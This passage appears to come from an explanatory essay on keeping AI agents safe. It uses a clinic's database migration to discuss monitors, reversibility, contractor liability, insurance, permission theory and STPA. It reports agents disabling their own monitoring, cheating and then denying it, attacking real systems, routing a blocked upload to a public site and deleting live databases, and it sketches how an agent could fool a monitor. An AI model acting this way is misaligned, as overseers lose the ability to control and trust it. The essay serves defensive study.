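All these monitors must keep working while the agent runs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. The agent must therefore not control its monitor, whatever it believes its instructions permit. Schneider's result also depends on this separation, which is one of Anderson's three tests for an access control.

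Welding rules apply the same idea physically. When someone welds inside a tank, the gas cylinders stay outside, and so does an attendant who watches the welder and has a rescue plan. If the welder collapses, the attendant can reach the gas supply without going in.

The clinic should run its monitor on another machine, under an account the agent never has access to. Only the manager should be able to change what triggers an alarm or who receives it. The monitor should also send a report every minute to confirm that it is working, and if the reports stop, another program should disable the agent's accounts. A harmless network fault may sometimes interrupt the work this way, but the clinic can accept that for one weekend.

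### What can be undone

In a nuclear plant, the last two of the five levels of defence limit the consequences of an accident. The clinic's equivalents are backups, staged changes, a way to return to the old system and an emergency plan.

GitLab had several kinds of backup in 2017, but the regular copies of the database had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions. The backup program emailed warnings, but the mail system rejected them. The company recovered most of its data because an engineer happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier for another purpose, but it lost the changes made after that. A backup is a dependable layer only after someone has restored data from it, and the time this takes is part of the response time. If restoring the clinic's database takes five hours and the fault appears at eight on Monday, the database will not be back in time for that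 morning's appointments.

Making changes in stages limits how much a mistake can affect. The clinic could have the agent move one doctor's appointments first and let a receptionist use them for a day before the agent moves the rest. If the agent confuses days and months in the dates, staff only have to correct one doctor's diary. A leak in the first stage can still be serious, because one patient's records may be enough to cause harm.

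Whether an action is reversible depends on how much time has passed and on what other people have done since.

| Action | What could undo it | When this stops working | How to gain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Unlocking it, or restoring a backup | When the last good copy is gone | Recoverable deletion |
| Switching to the new system | Switching back | When the new system holds bookings that exist nowhere else | A separate record of every new booking |
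| Texting patients | Nothing, though a second text can correct the first | When the message leaves | An outbox that holds messages for an hour |
| Paying a supplier | Cancelling the payment or getting a refund | When the money has moved and the supplier won't return it | A delay before payment, and a limit on the total |
| Leaking a password | Changing it | When someone has used it | Passwords that expire quickly |
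| Leaking patients' records | Nothing | When an outsider has read them | None after the leak, so the network has to prevent it |

Some actions appear reversible only because they are delayed. Some email services show an "undo" button after the user clicks "send", which works because the service waits several seconds before sending the message. The clinic can delay texts and payments in the same way.

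The last two rows both describe leaks. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but a patient cannot change a past diagnosis, so monitoring and backups do little about the harm from leaking one. Giving the agent invented records, as suggested in the clinic's scope, would be safer because it would have no real diagnoses to leak.

People need to know what to do when something goes wrong and nobody can undo it. Offshore operators must test their emergency plans in regular drills based on realistic scenarios, and must analyse each drill for weaknesses. The clinic's plan should say who disables the agent, who contacts the company that runs the model and who tells the patients. If the clinic is in Britain, it normally has 72 hours after discovering a leak of personal data to report it to the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It needs the agent's logs for that report,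 so whoever stops the agent should save them before restoring anything.

The clinic should also print the coming week's appointments on Friday, so that staff can still see patients on Monday even if the database fails in a way nobody anticipated.

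## What keeps a human contractor honest: licences, liability and reputation

If the clinic hired a human database specialist for the weekend, it would probably set looser limits than it sets for an agent, because it could count on the specialist's training, fear of a lawsuit and hope of more work. The specialist would also know not to leave patients' records on a train, even if the contract didn't mention it. These restraints apply even to actions that nobody thought to forbid, so it matters whether agents have anything equivalent.

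### What the site owner owes

Site owners also have duties towards contractors. American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow a process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. Its contractor provisions cover maintenance, major renovation and specialist work near a hazardous process, but not incidental services such as cleaning or catering.

Before choosing a contractor, the plant must obtain and evaluate the contractor's safety record. It must then explain the known hazards and the emergency plan, and control who enters the area. It keeps a log of injuries to the contractor's workers and periodically evaluates the contractor's performance. The contractor must train its workers, record how it checked that they understood, and make sure they follow the site's rules. It must also tell the plant about any special hazards its work creates and any others it finds, which can help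 catch dangers the plant's own staff have missed.

The plant must start an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. If the incident involved the contractor's work, the investigation team must include one of the contractor's employees.

The clinic can do much of this for an agent. It can ask how the model performed on similar jobs, describe the old database's known quirks, and evaluate the agent again whenever the developer changes the model. The investigation is harder to copy. A contractor's employee can explain why the crew closed a valve, but an agent's account of its own mistake may be wrong, and most of the models that the UK government caught cheating would not admit it. The clinic would do better to involve someone from the developer and rely on the logs.

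### Licences, bonds and insurance

In many places an electrician needs a licence, which usually requires training and an exam. The licence keeps some incompetent people out of the trade. It also gives licensed electricians something to lose, because the licensing authority can withdraw it.

On a large job, the client may also ask for a performance bond. A company called a surety promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the contractor fails to do the work, and can then recover the money from the contractor. The surety therefore has good reason to examine the contractor's finances and past work before it signs. Liability insurance, by contrast, pays people whom the contractor harms, and the insurer normally bears that cost, although it may raise the contractor's premium afterwards.

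### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters someone who weighs costs and benefits if

*d* × *L* > *g*

where *d* is the chance that somebody detects the wrongdoing and holds the wrongdoer responsible, *L* is the loss the wrongdoer would actually suffer, and *g* is the gain from doing wrong.

Suppose the specialist could save £500 of time by not comparing the two databases. If the clinic has a 1 in 10 chance of finding out and would recover £20,000, the expected loss is £2,000, so skipping the comparison is not worthwhile. But if the specialist works through a company that owns only £3,000, the expected loss falls to £300, which is less than the £500 saved. Reputation can make up the difference, because someone with little money may still lose years of work if a client complains to other clinics.

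In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish wrongdoers who escape detection from those who cannot pay damages, two problems that earlier economists had tended to treat as one. The distinction matters because a court can make up for a low chance of detection by awarding higher damages, but this does not further deter someone who could not pay the lower amount.

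In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell models how limited assets affect the care people take. Care that costs *x* reduces the probability of an accident to *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *ℓ*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. But suppose the person who might cause the accident must pay for any harm, cares only about the average outcome and has assets *y* smaller than *ℓ*. That person minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and so takes too little care.

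For example, suppose a £2,000 check would halve the yearly chance of a £1 million data leak, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would prevent £5,000 of harm on average, so it is worth its cost. Whether a firm buys it depends on the firm's assets and the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so buying the check removes its liability.

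| Firm's assets | Saved by the check under strict liability | Saved under negligence | Does the firm buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £500 | £1,000 | No |
| £300,000 | £1,500 | £3,000 | Only under negligence |
| £1 million | £5,000 | £10,000 | Yes |

### An agent with nothing to lose

An agent has no money, licence or career, so *L* is zero and no penalty can deter it, however good the monitoring. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) considers whether developers could change this by giving agents interests of their own, but he thinks it could easily backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

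The law therefore has to put pressure on the people and companies behind the agent. Shavell considered making one party liable for harm that another causes, as employers are for their employees. This reduces risk if the liable party has assets at stake and can control what the other does. Kolt suggests dividing liability over AI agents by similar criteria, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the clinic's case, the model's developer can change the model and probably has the most money, but only the clinic decides which passwords to hand over.

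Kolt warns against copying the law of human agents too closely. Under that law, a principal's liability often depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a company could reduce its liability by supervising them less. A more promising rule makes principals liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Kolt thinks lawmakers could write a comparable rule for companies that design or deploy AI agents.

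But that rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Much would depend on how broadly a court described the harm. Microsoft's engineers probably could not have foreseen that their agent would upload a screenshot to a free text-recognition site, but they could have foreseen that an agent with open internet access might send data somewhere it should not go. If courts use the broader description, a company cannot escape liability just because its agent caused the harm in an unexpected way.

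Existing law already holds some deployers liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Moving liability to a deployer achieves less if the deployer is a start-up with little money. Shavell discusses several remedies, and all of them have drawbacks:

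- Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for the risk it creates through its premium. But if the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is, the firm may take even less care than it would with only its own assets at stake. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.
- A minimum level of assets ensures that firms can pay. It also excludes some firms that could afford the average cost of the harm but not the worst case.
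- Safety regulation works directly, whatever the firm owns, but only if the regulator knows which precautions to demand. For novel actions, it often won't.
- Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, though they are expensive to impose.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt groups the traditional ways of controlling human agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement. None works for AI agents quite as it does for people.

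| Remedy | What carries over | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The companies behind the agent respond to profits and damages | The agent has no stake of its own, and many of its failures come from incompetence |
| Monitoring | Software can record every action | The agent may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow |
| Enforcement | The client can end the job and withdraw access | The agent has no fear of fines, prison or disgrace |

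Incentives suit people better than AI agents because they address the problem economists mostly worry about, which is an agent who could do the job well but would rather serve themselves. An AI agent often doesn't know how to handle an unfamiliar task, and a bonus would not help with that. Anthropic's Mythos 5 fits neither description well, since its attack on real systems was skilful but served its assigned task, and it is hard to see how a bonus would have helped.

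Human experts are already hard to monitor because clients often hire them for work that nobody on staff can do or judge. Kolt argues that AI agents are even more opaque, because researchers do not fully understand how large models reach their decisions and outsiders know little about how companies build and test them. Using other AI agents as monitors would help with speed, but they are vulnerable to many of the same problems. But researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they could never run on people. Anthropic, for example, restarted Mythos 5 from a point partway through its attack and gave it different evidence.

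Enforcement is also weaker when a client depends too heavily on an agent to stop it. If an agent runs a clinic's bookings and nobody remembers how to do them by hand, the clinic may put up with a good deal of bad behaviour before switching the agent off.

Under agency law, human agents generally may not delegate their work unless the principal has agreed or an emergency leaves no time to ask. This rule would be fairly easy to adopt for AI agents. A harness could require the user's consent before an agent starts a sub-agent.

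### The terms nobody writes down

Even a client with a good lawyer cannot write a complete contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on decades of work in economics and law to explain why. People can't foresee every situation, and describing all the ones they can foresee would cost too much. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. And sometimes both sides prefer to leave a question open until they know more.

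Their main example, borrowed from earlier AI research, is a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. Somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person with the same contract would walk round the vase, because the law and shared customs add a term against breaking the client's property. Someone who ignored that term might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed.

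Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their instructions. They do not think developers can achieve this by programming in a fixed list of values. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients, but it may be wrong again if the vase is sacred to those patients.

Today's agents run on language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so most of them, unlike that robot, could probably say that they shouldn't break a client's vase. But an agent can learn a norm without following it, as Mythos 5's attacks showed.

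Other missing terms are local facts that general knowledge would not supply, such as which old experiment files belong to a colleague. A new employee might not know this either, but would probably ask before deleting the files, partly for fear of how the colleague would react.

The economics of incomplete contracts offers two more practical ideas. One is to settle in advance who decides when a situation isn't covered by the contract, as the clinic's scope does by naming the manager on call. The other comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure can reduce the effort people put into everything else. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, training an agent mainly on whether it finishes tasks may teach it to take less care over side effects, which are harder to score.

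### What exists for agents so far

Every restraint on a contractor has some counterpart for agents, but most are new or incomplete.

| Restraint on a contractor | Counterpart for an agent | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Certification and outside tests | Auditors can certify how a company manages AI under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, but this does not license an agent for a particular job |
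| Registered name | An identifier linked to a responsible person or company | Draft proposals, based on existing login standards |
| Bond and insurance | Insurance for the developer or deployer | Some insurers sell it, while others are excluding AI |
| Legal liability | Liability of the developer or deployer | Older law applies in some cases, but how to divide liability is unsettled |
| Reputation and repeat business | The reputation of the developer and its product | Works on companies, though a model can change under the same product name |
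| Professional norms | Training the model to behave well | Common but unreliable |
| Common sense | The model's general knowledge, plus local limits that the user writes down | Good on general customs, poor on unwritten local rules |

Liability and reputation both depend on knowing whose agent did something. A builder's van has a name on the side, but a website may not be able to tell an agent from its user. The US standards agency NIST began working on this in 2026. Its draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to test how existing standards could identify agents, link them to the people they act for and record what they do. NIST also asks in the draft how to limit an agent to the access it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", so it did not yet have an answer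 to the main difficulty with setting an agent's scope.

The project would cover agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, although these are the ones a stranger would most need to identify. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was due to discuss its next steps in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

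Insurance has developed faster, but in two directions. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, and its definition of generative AI includes systems that write code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

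Insurers that cover cyberattacks have mostly been clarifying their policies instead, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most of these policies are written for security breaches, such as break-ins, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with a coding agent that deleted the live databases of a company called PocketOS in April 2026. If the clinic's agent did the same, its cyber policy might not cover the loss because there was no intruder, and its general policy might exclude AI.

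A few companies, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover for specific AI failures such as false outputs. But Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence about AI risks, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers have little claims history for setting prices and that most businesses have not bought such a policy.

Shavell's model suggests that insurance will make deployers more careful only if insurers can see what precautions the deployers take. A start-up called Harbor hopes to get this information by monitoring all of a customer's agents, and it would also block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would lose money when its monitor missed something, so it would have a better incentive to catch problems than most makers of monitors have.

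### One model, millions of jobs

If a human specialist repeatedly confuses days and months, a few clients suffer and eventually stop hiring that person. If a widely used model makes the same mistake, thousands of clinics may have the problem at the same time. Replacing the agent with another copy of the same model doesn't fix it. Common-cause failures like this across separate businesses also make insurance much harder to provide.

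Suppose 10,000 clinics hire different specialists, and each clinic has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an error that costs £50,000. An insurer must collect £50 a year from each clinic to cover the average cost. It can expect ten claims a year, and more than 20 only about once in 600 years. If all the clinics instead use the same AI model, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a hidden flaw causes the same loss at every clinic, the average cost is still £50 per clinic. But in a year when the flaw causes those losses, the insurer owes £500 million, a thousand times its annual premiums.

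Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes an entire production run of faulty goods, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which a single model causes losses at many organisations. A clinic could therefore lose its cover when the same model has also caused losses elsewhere and its developer may not be able to pay everyone.

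Flaws can also be easier to find and fix when every copy of a model shares them. A specialist who does 200 jobs a year would encounter a flaw that appears once in 100,000 jobs about once every 500 years. In a model that does a million jobs a day, the same flaw would appear about ten times a day, so the developer could find it quickly if users noticed and reported it. When a human contractor learns from an accident, others have to hear about it and change their habits, and some never will. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct it once for every customer.

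Some customers run models on their own machines and may keep the uncorrected version for years. Correcting the model also won't help if the flaw is in a customer's harness or access settings. A bad correction spreads as quickly as a good one, so developers have reason to try each new version on a small share of jobs first. The clinic should repeat its own tests after an update, even if the product's name has not changed.

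Scale also changes how much is worth spending on safety. A developer could justify spending £1 million to remove a flaw that causes an average of 10p of harm per job, if the model will do more than ten million jobs. But the developer has this incentive only if it has to pay for the harm. If its contracts make customers bear the losses, each clinic loses too little to sue over, and the developer may be slow to act unless the flaw starts to damage its reputation.

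## Actions that nobody foresaw

Permits, checklists and inspections all rely on somebody being able to list the hazards before the work starts. This is usually possible for welding or pipework, because people have done such work for generations and recorded what went wrong. An agent that devises its own methods can act in ways that no such list covers. Some layers of protection then become nearly useless, while others work almost as well as before, depending on how the action is new.

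### Three surprises at the clinic

The clinic's agent could do something nobody thought of. Suppose the usual copying program fails on a damaged table, so the agent writes its own, which reads the database's files straight from the disk. Databases often leave deleted entries on the disk until they need the space, so the new copy includes records that patients had asked the clinic to erase. Anthropic describes a similar improvisation by one of its own agents. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the automated approver blocked the attempt.

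Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. The clinic's scope lets the agent write to the new database and connect the booking software to it, but gives it no way to contact patients. But the booking software texts a confirmation whenever a new appointment appears. If the agent connects the software and then adds 3,000 missing appointments, 3,000 patients get a text in the middle of the night.

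A familiar action may have a different effect in a new setting. Shutting down an old server and starting it again is a routine repair. Its replacement is a rented virtual machine with a temporary disk that is erased whenever the machine shuts down. If somebody has put the database on that disk, the same repair erases the database.

Engineers faced the last two problems long before AI agents existed. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an English chemical reactor whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if any fault occurred. A gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling. The computer held the water at its low setting, as specified, and the reactor overheated and discharged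 its contents into the air, although no component had failed.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store, and the backup computer, which ran the same software, failed too. Leveson argues more generally that nobody can tell whether even a reliable valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

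Checking permissions one at a time will miss dangers that arise only when permissions are combined, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Forty permitted operations make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, without counting the different orders in which they could be carried out.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a partial shortcut. Spera represents a system as a set of rules, each stating which capabilities together produce a further one. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can reach from *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Let *u*₁ be adding appointments, *u*₂ a live connection to the booking software, and *f* texting patients:

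cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Neither capability reaches *f* alone, but the two together do. The same can happen with two agents that each pass a safety check separately. A computer can calculate the closure quickly, so a company could run this audit whenever it grants a new permission.

The audit can use only rules that somebody has written down. If nobody at the clinic remembers that the booking software sends texts, the calculation will not reveal it. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often combinations are dangerous.

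### Permission to run any program

An administrator who permits an agent to run a program that only counts records knows roughly what to expect. But a general-purpose tool, such as the program that runs Python code, can do anything the user's account allows. An agent with permission to run it can write a new program to read files, delete them or send them elsewhere, so a list of permitted commands does little to limit the agent if Python is on it.

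Many people grant this permission. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules for Python or similar tools, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

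Most of these users probably just wanted fewer interruptions. Someone who writes a rule allowing Python may be thinking of the test script the agent has run twenty times that morning, but the rule also covers any script the agent writes later. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

The clinic can still let its agent run Python if it limits what the programs can reach. A Python program using a read-only account cannot change the old database, however it is written. The protection then depends on the list of accounts, addresses and files that the programs can use.

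### What no checker can decide

Computer scientists have known for half a century that even questions about permissions can be impossible to answer in general. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" if a command can put it in a cell that did not already contain it. The clinic might ask whether any sequence of commands could give its agent the right to delete the old database.

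Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine whether a right will leak for every set of commands and every starting table. They showed how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rows in the table represent cells of the machine's memory, and rights represent the symbols in them. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can predict whether the right will leak in every such system.

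This result does not make any particular system unsafe or prevent anyone from proving that one is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would have to study restricted or individual cases. Several restrictions make it possible to determine whether a system is safe.

| Permission system | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
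|---|---|
| Any commands at all | No |
| No command creates new users or objects | Yes, though it may take impractically long |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but few realistic systems are this simple |
| Owners control access under the Graham-Denning scheme | Yes, in time proportional to the cube of the system's size |

The last row comes from Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, which calls it a myth that the problem is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files. Their later paper, *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrects two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem of the 1976 paper still holds.

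The clinic can choose a system simple enough to check by eye. If the agent cannot create accounts or change anyone's rights, the table never changes, and the technician can look up what the agent may do. Checking is harder when agents can start sub-agents and pass permissions to them.

But the table lists only rights, so it can show that the agent is allowed to write to the new database, but not whether the agent will write nonsense there.

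Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that no checker can always tell from a program's text whether running it would delete a database. Suppose a checker could. Someone could give it a program that performs a long calculation and then deletes the database. Because the deletion happens only if the calculation ends, the checker would have to be able to tell, for any given calculation, whether it ends, which is impossible.

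Monitoring a program as it runs is easier than predicting what it will do, because the monitor only has to recognise a deletion when the program requests one. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every action on a list of harmful actions without stopping anything else, as long as it observes every action and can block each one in time. This agrees with Schneider's result that a monitor can enforce rules against definite bad events. These results favour checking deletions at the database, which every deletion must reach, over judging each script beforehand.

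Undecidability doesn't make it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance, although *SoK* (2025), a review of the mismatch between agents' permissions and how far they can be trusted, argues that it does. A checker that must err on some programs may still err very rarely on the programs people actually run, and testers can measure how often. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorems set no minimum average error. A low average is less reassuring against an attacker, who can search for the cases the checker gets wrong.

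The same review makes the better point that a table of rights cannot distinguish between two uses of the same permission. For example, permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes, but it also lets the agent collect password-reset links.

### Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

Fail-safe defaults block any action that is not on a list of permitted actions, but this helps with only one of the clinic's three surprises.

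| What is new | With a list of forbidden actions | With a list of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself | It goes ahead | The harness blocks it, unless a general-purpose tool on the list can perform it |
| The combination | It goes ahead, unless somebody forbade that combination | It goes ahead, because every step is on the list |
| The setting | It goes ahead if it was harmless before | It goes ahead if it was useful before |

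A rule can take some account of the setting. Anthropic notes that the same command for uploading code can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. Its automated approver now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. That closes one gap because somebody realised that the destination mattered, but perhaps nobody at the clinic will realise that the type of disk matters.

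A stricter list also blocks more, and Amer and colleagues point out that blocking more is not automatically safer, because the blocked material may include a warning or a remedy. If the clinic's agent cannot send messages and discovers on Saturday that the backup has been failing since spring, it can only write this in a log that nobody will read until Monday. The clinic could give it one narrow channel, such as an alarm that calls the manager and carries a short note.

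### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, makes the most direct case against borrowing industrial safety methods for very capable AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had called it a serious mistake to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. He wanted developers to write specifications, perhaps hundreds of pages long, setting out required behaviours and acceptable errors for each kind of use. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Byrnes replied that such a document would not work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do a top human expert's work independently.

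The argument starts from what high-reliability engineering requires. Engineers must know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about, and what conditions it will face, including temperatures, loads and people trying to break it. They also need a deep model of how it works, so that they can predict the performance of the whole from the properties of the parts. They then compare large amounts of test data with the model, because a surprising measurement can reveal something the model left out even if the device passes. Some of Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked inside the Sun's outer atmosphere, although they couldn't test it there first.

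Byrnes's next premise is that a highly autonomous agent is valuable because nobody can specify its actions. Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. An AI doing similar work would pursue tasks that people cannot yet imagine, by methods that do not yet exist, in a world that may have changed a lot. It might also work too fast for people to judge each decision.

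Byrnes concludes that no specification of the AI's actions could be adequate. A list of prohibitions does not solve the problem either. An AI that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI reliably follows the spirit, developers could replace the list with "Don't do bad things." Hundreds of pages of prohibitions therefore add little in either case, and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows the spirit.

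Byrnes still takes high-reliability engineering seriously. Much like the solar probe, such AIs will have to behave well without a rehearsal the first time they could seize power irreversibly. Byrnes therefore thinks engineers will need the same depth of understanding, but the specification will probably have to describe the AI's motives or disposition. He doesn't know how to write or test such a specification, and he doubts that AI companies have the ability or the will to do this properly.

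### Could narrower tasks be reliable enough?

One reader replied that engineers could aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate for a single response to a certain kind of attack. Car engineers can make a car safer without first solving every problem that cars cause for society.

Byrnes compared this plan to engineering a car for a dry, warm indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. Problems arise when someone drives it fast in cold rain. Engineers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use differ systematically from the test conditions. Byrnes accepts that language models may become very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. But that does not guarantee they will be reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and people still find ways to make models ignore their training.

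Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It has about a 90 per cent chance of completing the job without an error. If unfamiliar conditions reduce its accuracy to 99 per cent a step, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, so a small loss of robustness can matter more than a high test score.

Even so, the clinic's job is much closer to the indoor track than to founding Amazon. Staff know what the finished database should contain, and they can rehearse on a copy of the old server. They don't understand the agent deeply, but they understand a read-only account and an unplugged cable fairly well. If they rely on these restrictions, they need to understand them well and the agent much less, provided the agent cannot get around them.

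Byrnes also uses an analogy to answer the objection that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn from small mistakes. If people fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, they learn little by testing one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful. The analogy fits harms that occur only past a threshold and can't be undone. The clinic is a poor fit because it can move one doctor's appointments first and reverse any mistakes.

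### Specifying states instead of actions

A different reply is that people can say what must not happen without listing the ways it could happen. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested Leveson's accident model for this and gave the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers can treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, however the device gets there.

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines at every level of an organisation keep a system within constraints, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate because a part breaks, a warning is missing, an operator is confused or, as at the English reactor, several parts work correctly but should not have acted together.

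The practical method based on STAMP is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter, then identify the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
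3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, too early, too late, or last for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why that might happen, and design constraints to prevent it.

The handbook recommends combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten. It also warns against naming causes at this stage, because listing "brake failure" draws attention away from the other reasons a car might not stop. Leaving out causes makes the method suitable for novel actions. The clinic's list could be quite short.

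| State to prevent | What could detect it | A surprise it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot see the day's appointments | A separate program that looks up a test appointment every minute | The agent restarts the new server and its disk empties |
| Only one good copy of the records exists | A daily attempt to restore the backup | The agent overwrites the old database without deleting it |
| The new system holds records the clinic had erased | A comparison with the list of erased patients | The agent copies the raw files from the disk |
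| Patients receive messages the clinic did not intend | A limit on the number of texts waiting to go out | The booking software confirms 3,000 old appointments |
| Outsiders can read patients' records | A scan from outside the clinic's network, which covers only known locations | The agent leaves a temporary copy on a public address |

Whoever wrote the first row didn't need to foresee the emptying of disks. But the clinic had to know what it values and how to measure it, and the last row shows how hard measurement can be.

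Byrnes's essay answers a similar objection, that people need only specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes writes that engineers lack the deep understanding needed to guarantee that an AI will obey even that rule. Loopholes would also remain, and an agent could, for example, get past the test program in the first row by giving it an old list of appointments while the real database was down.

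This answer is strongest if the AI itself has to obey the rule. Under STPA, other parts of the system can enforce it. The limit on waiting texts works whether or not the agent understands or respects it. So the disagreement depends largely on whether the outside controls can constrain the agent in question. They probably can in a clinic with a well-designed network. But the very fast and numerous AIs that Byrnes has in mind would be more capable than the people designing the controls, and a short list of states could be no easier to enforce than a long list of actions.

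Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on public documents. They identified a hazard that safeguards might no longer match the current model's abilities. They also found that a correct order to stop an agent could arrive too late because the warning had waited in a queue or the company's procedure took too long.

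The researchers acknowledge that another team could reasonably draw the system differently and find other hazards. They had no data from inside a real company, so they could not confirm that any of the problems occur. One of the related methods assumes that everyone is trying to do the job under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

### Capping physical resources

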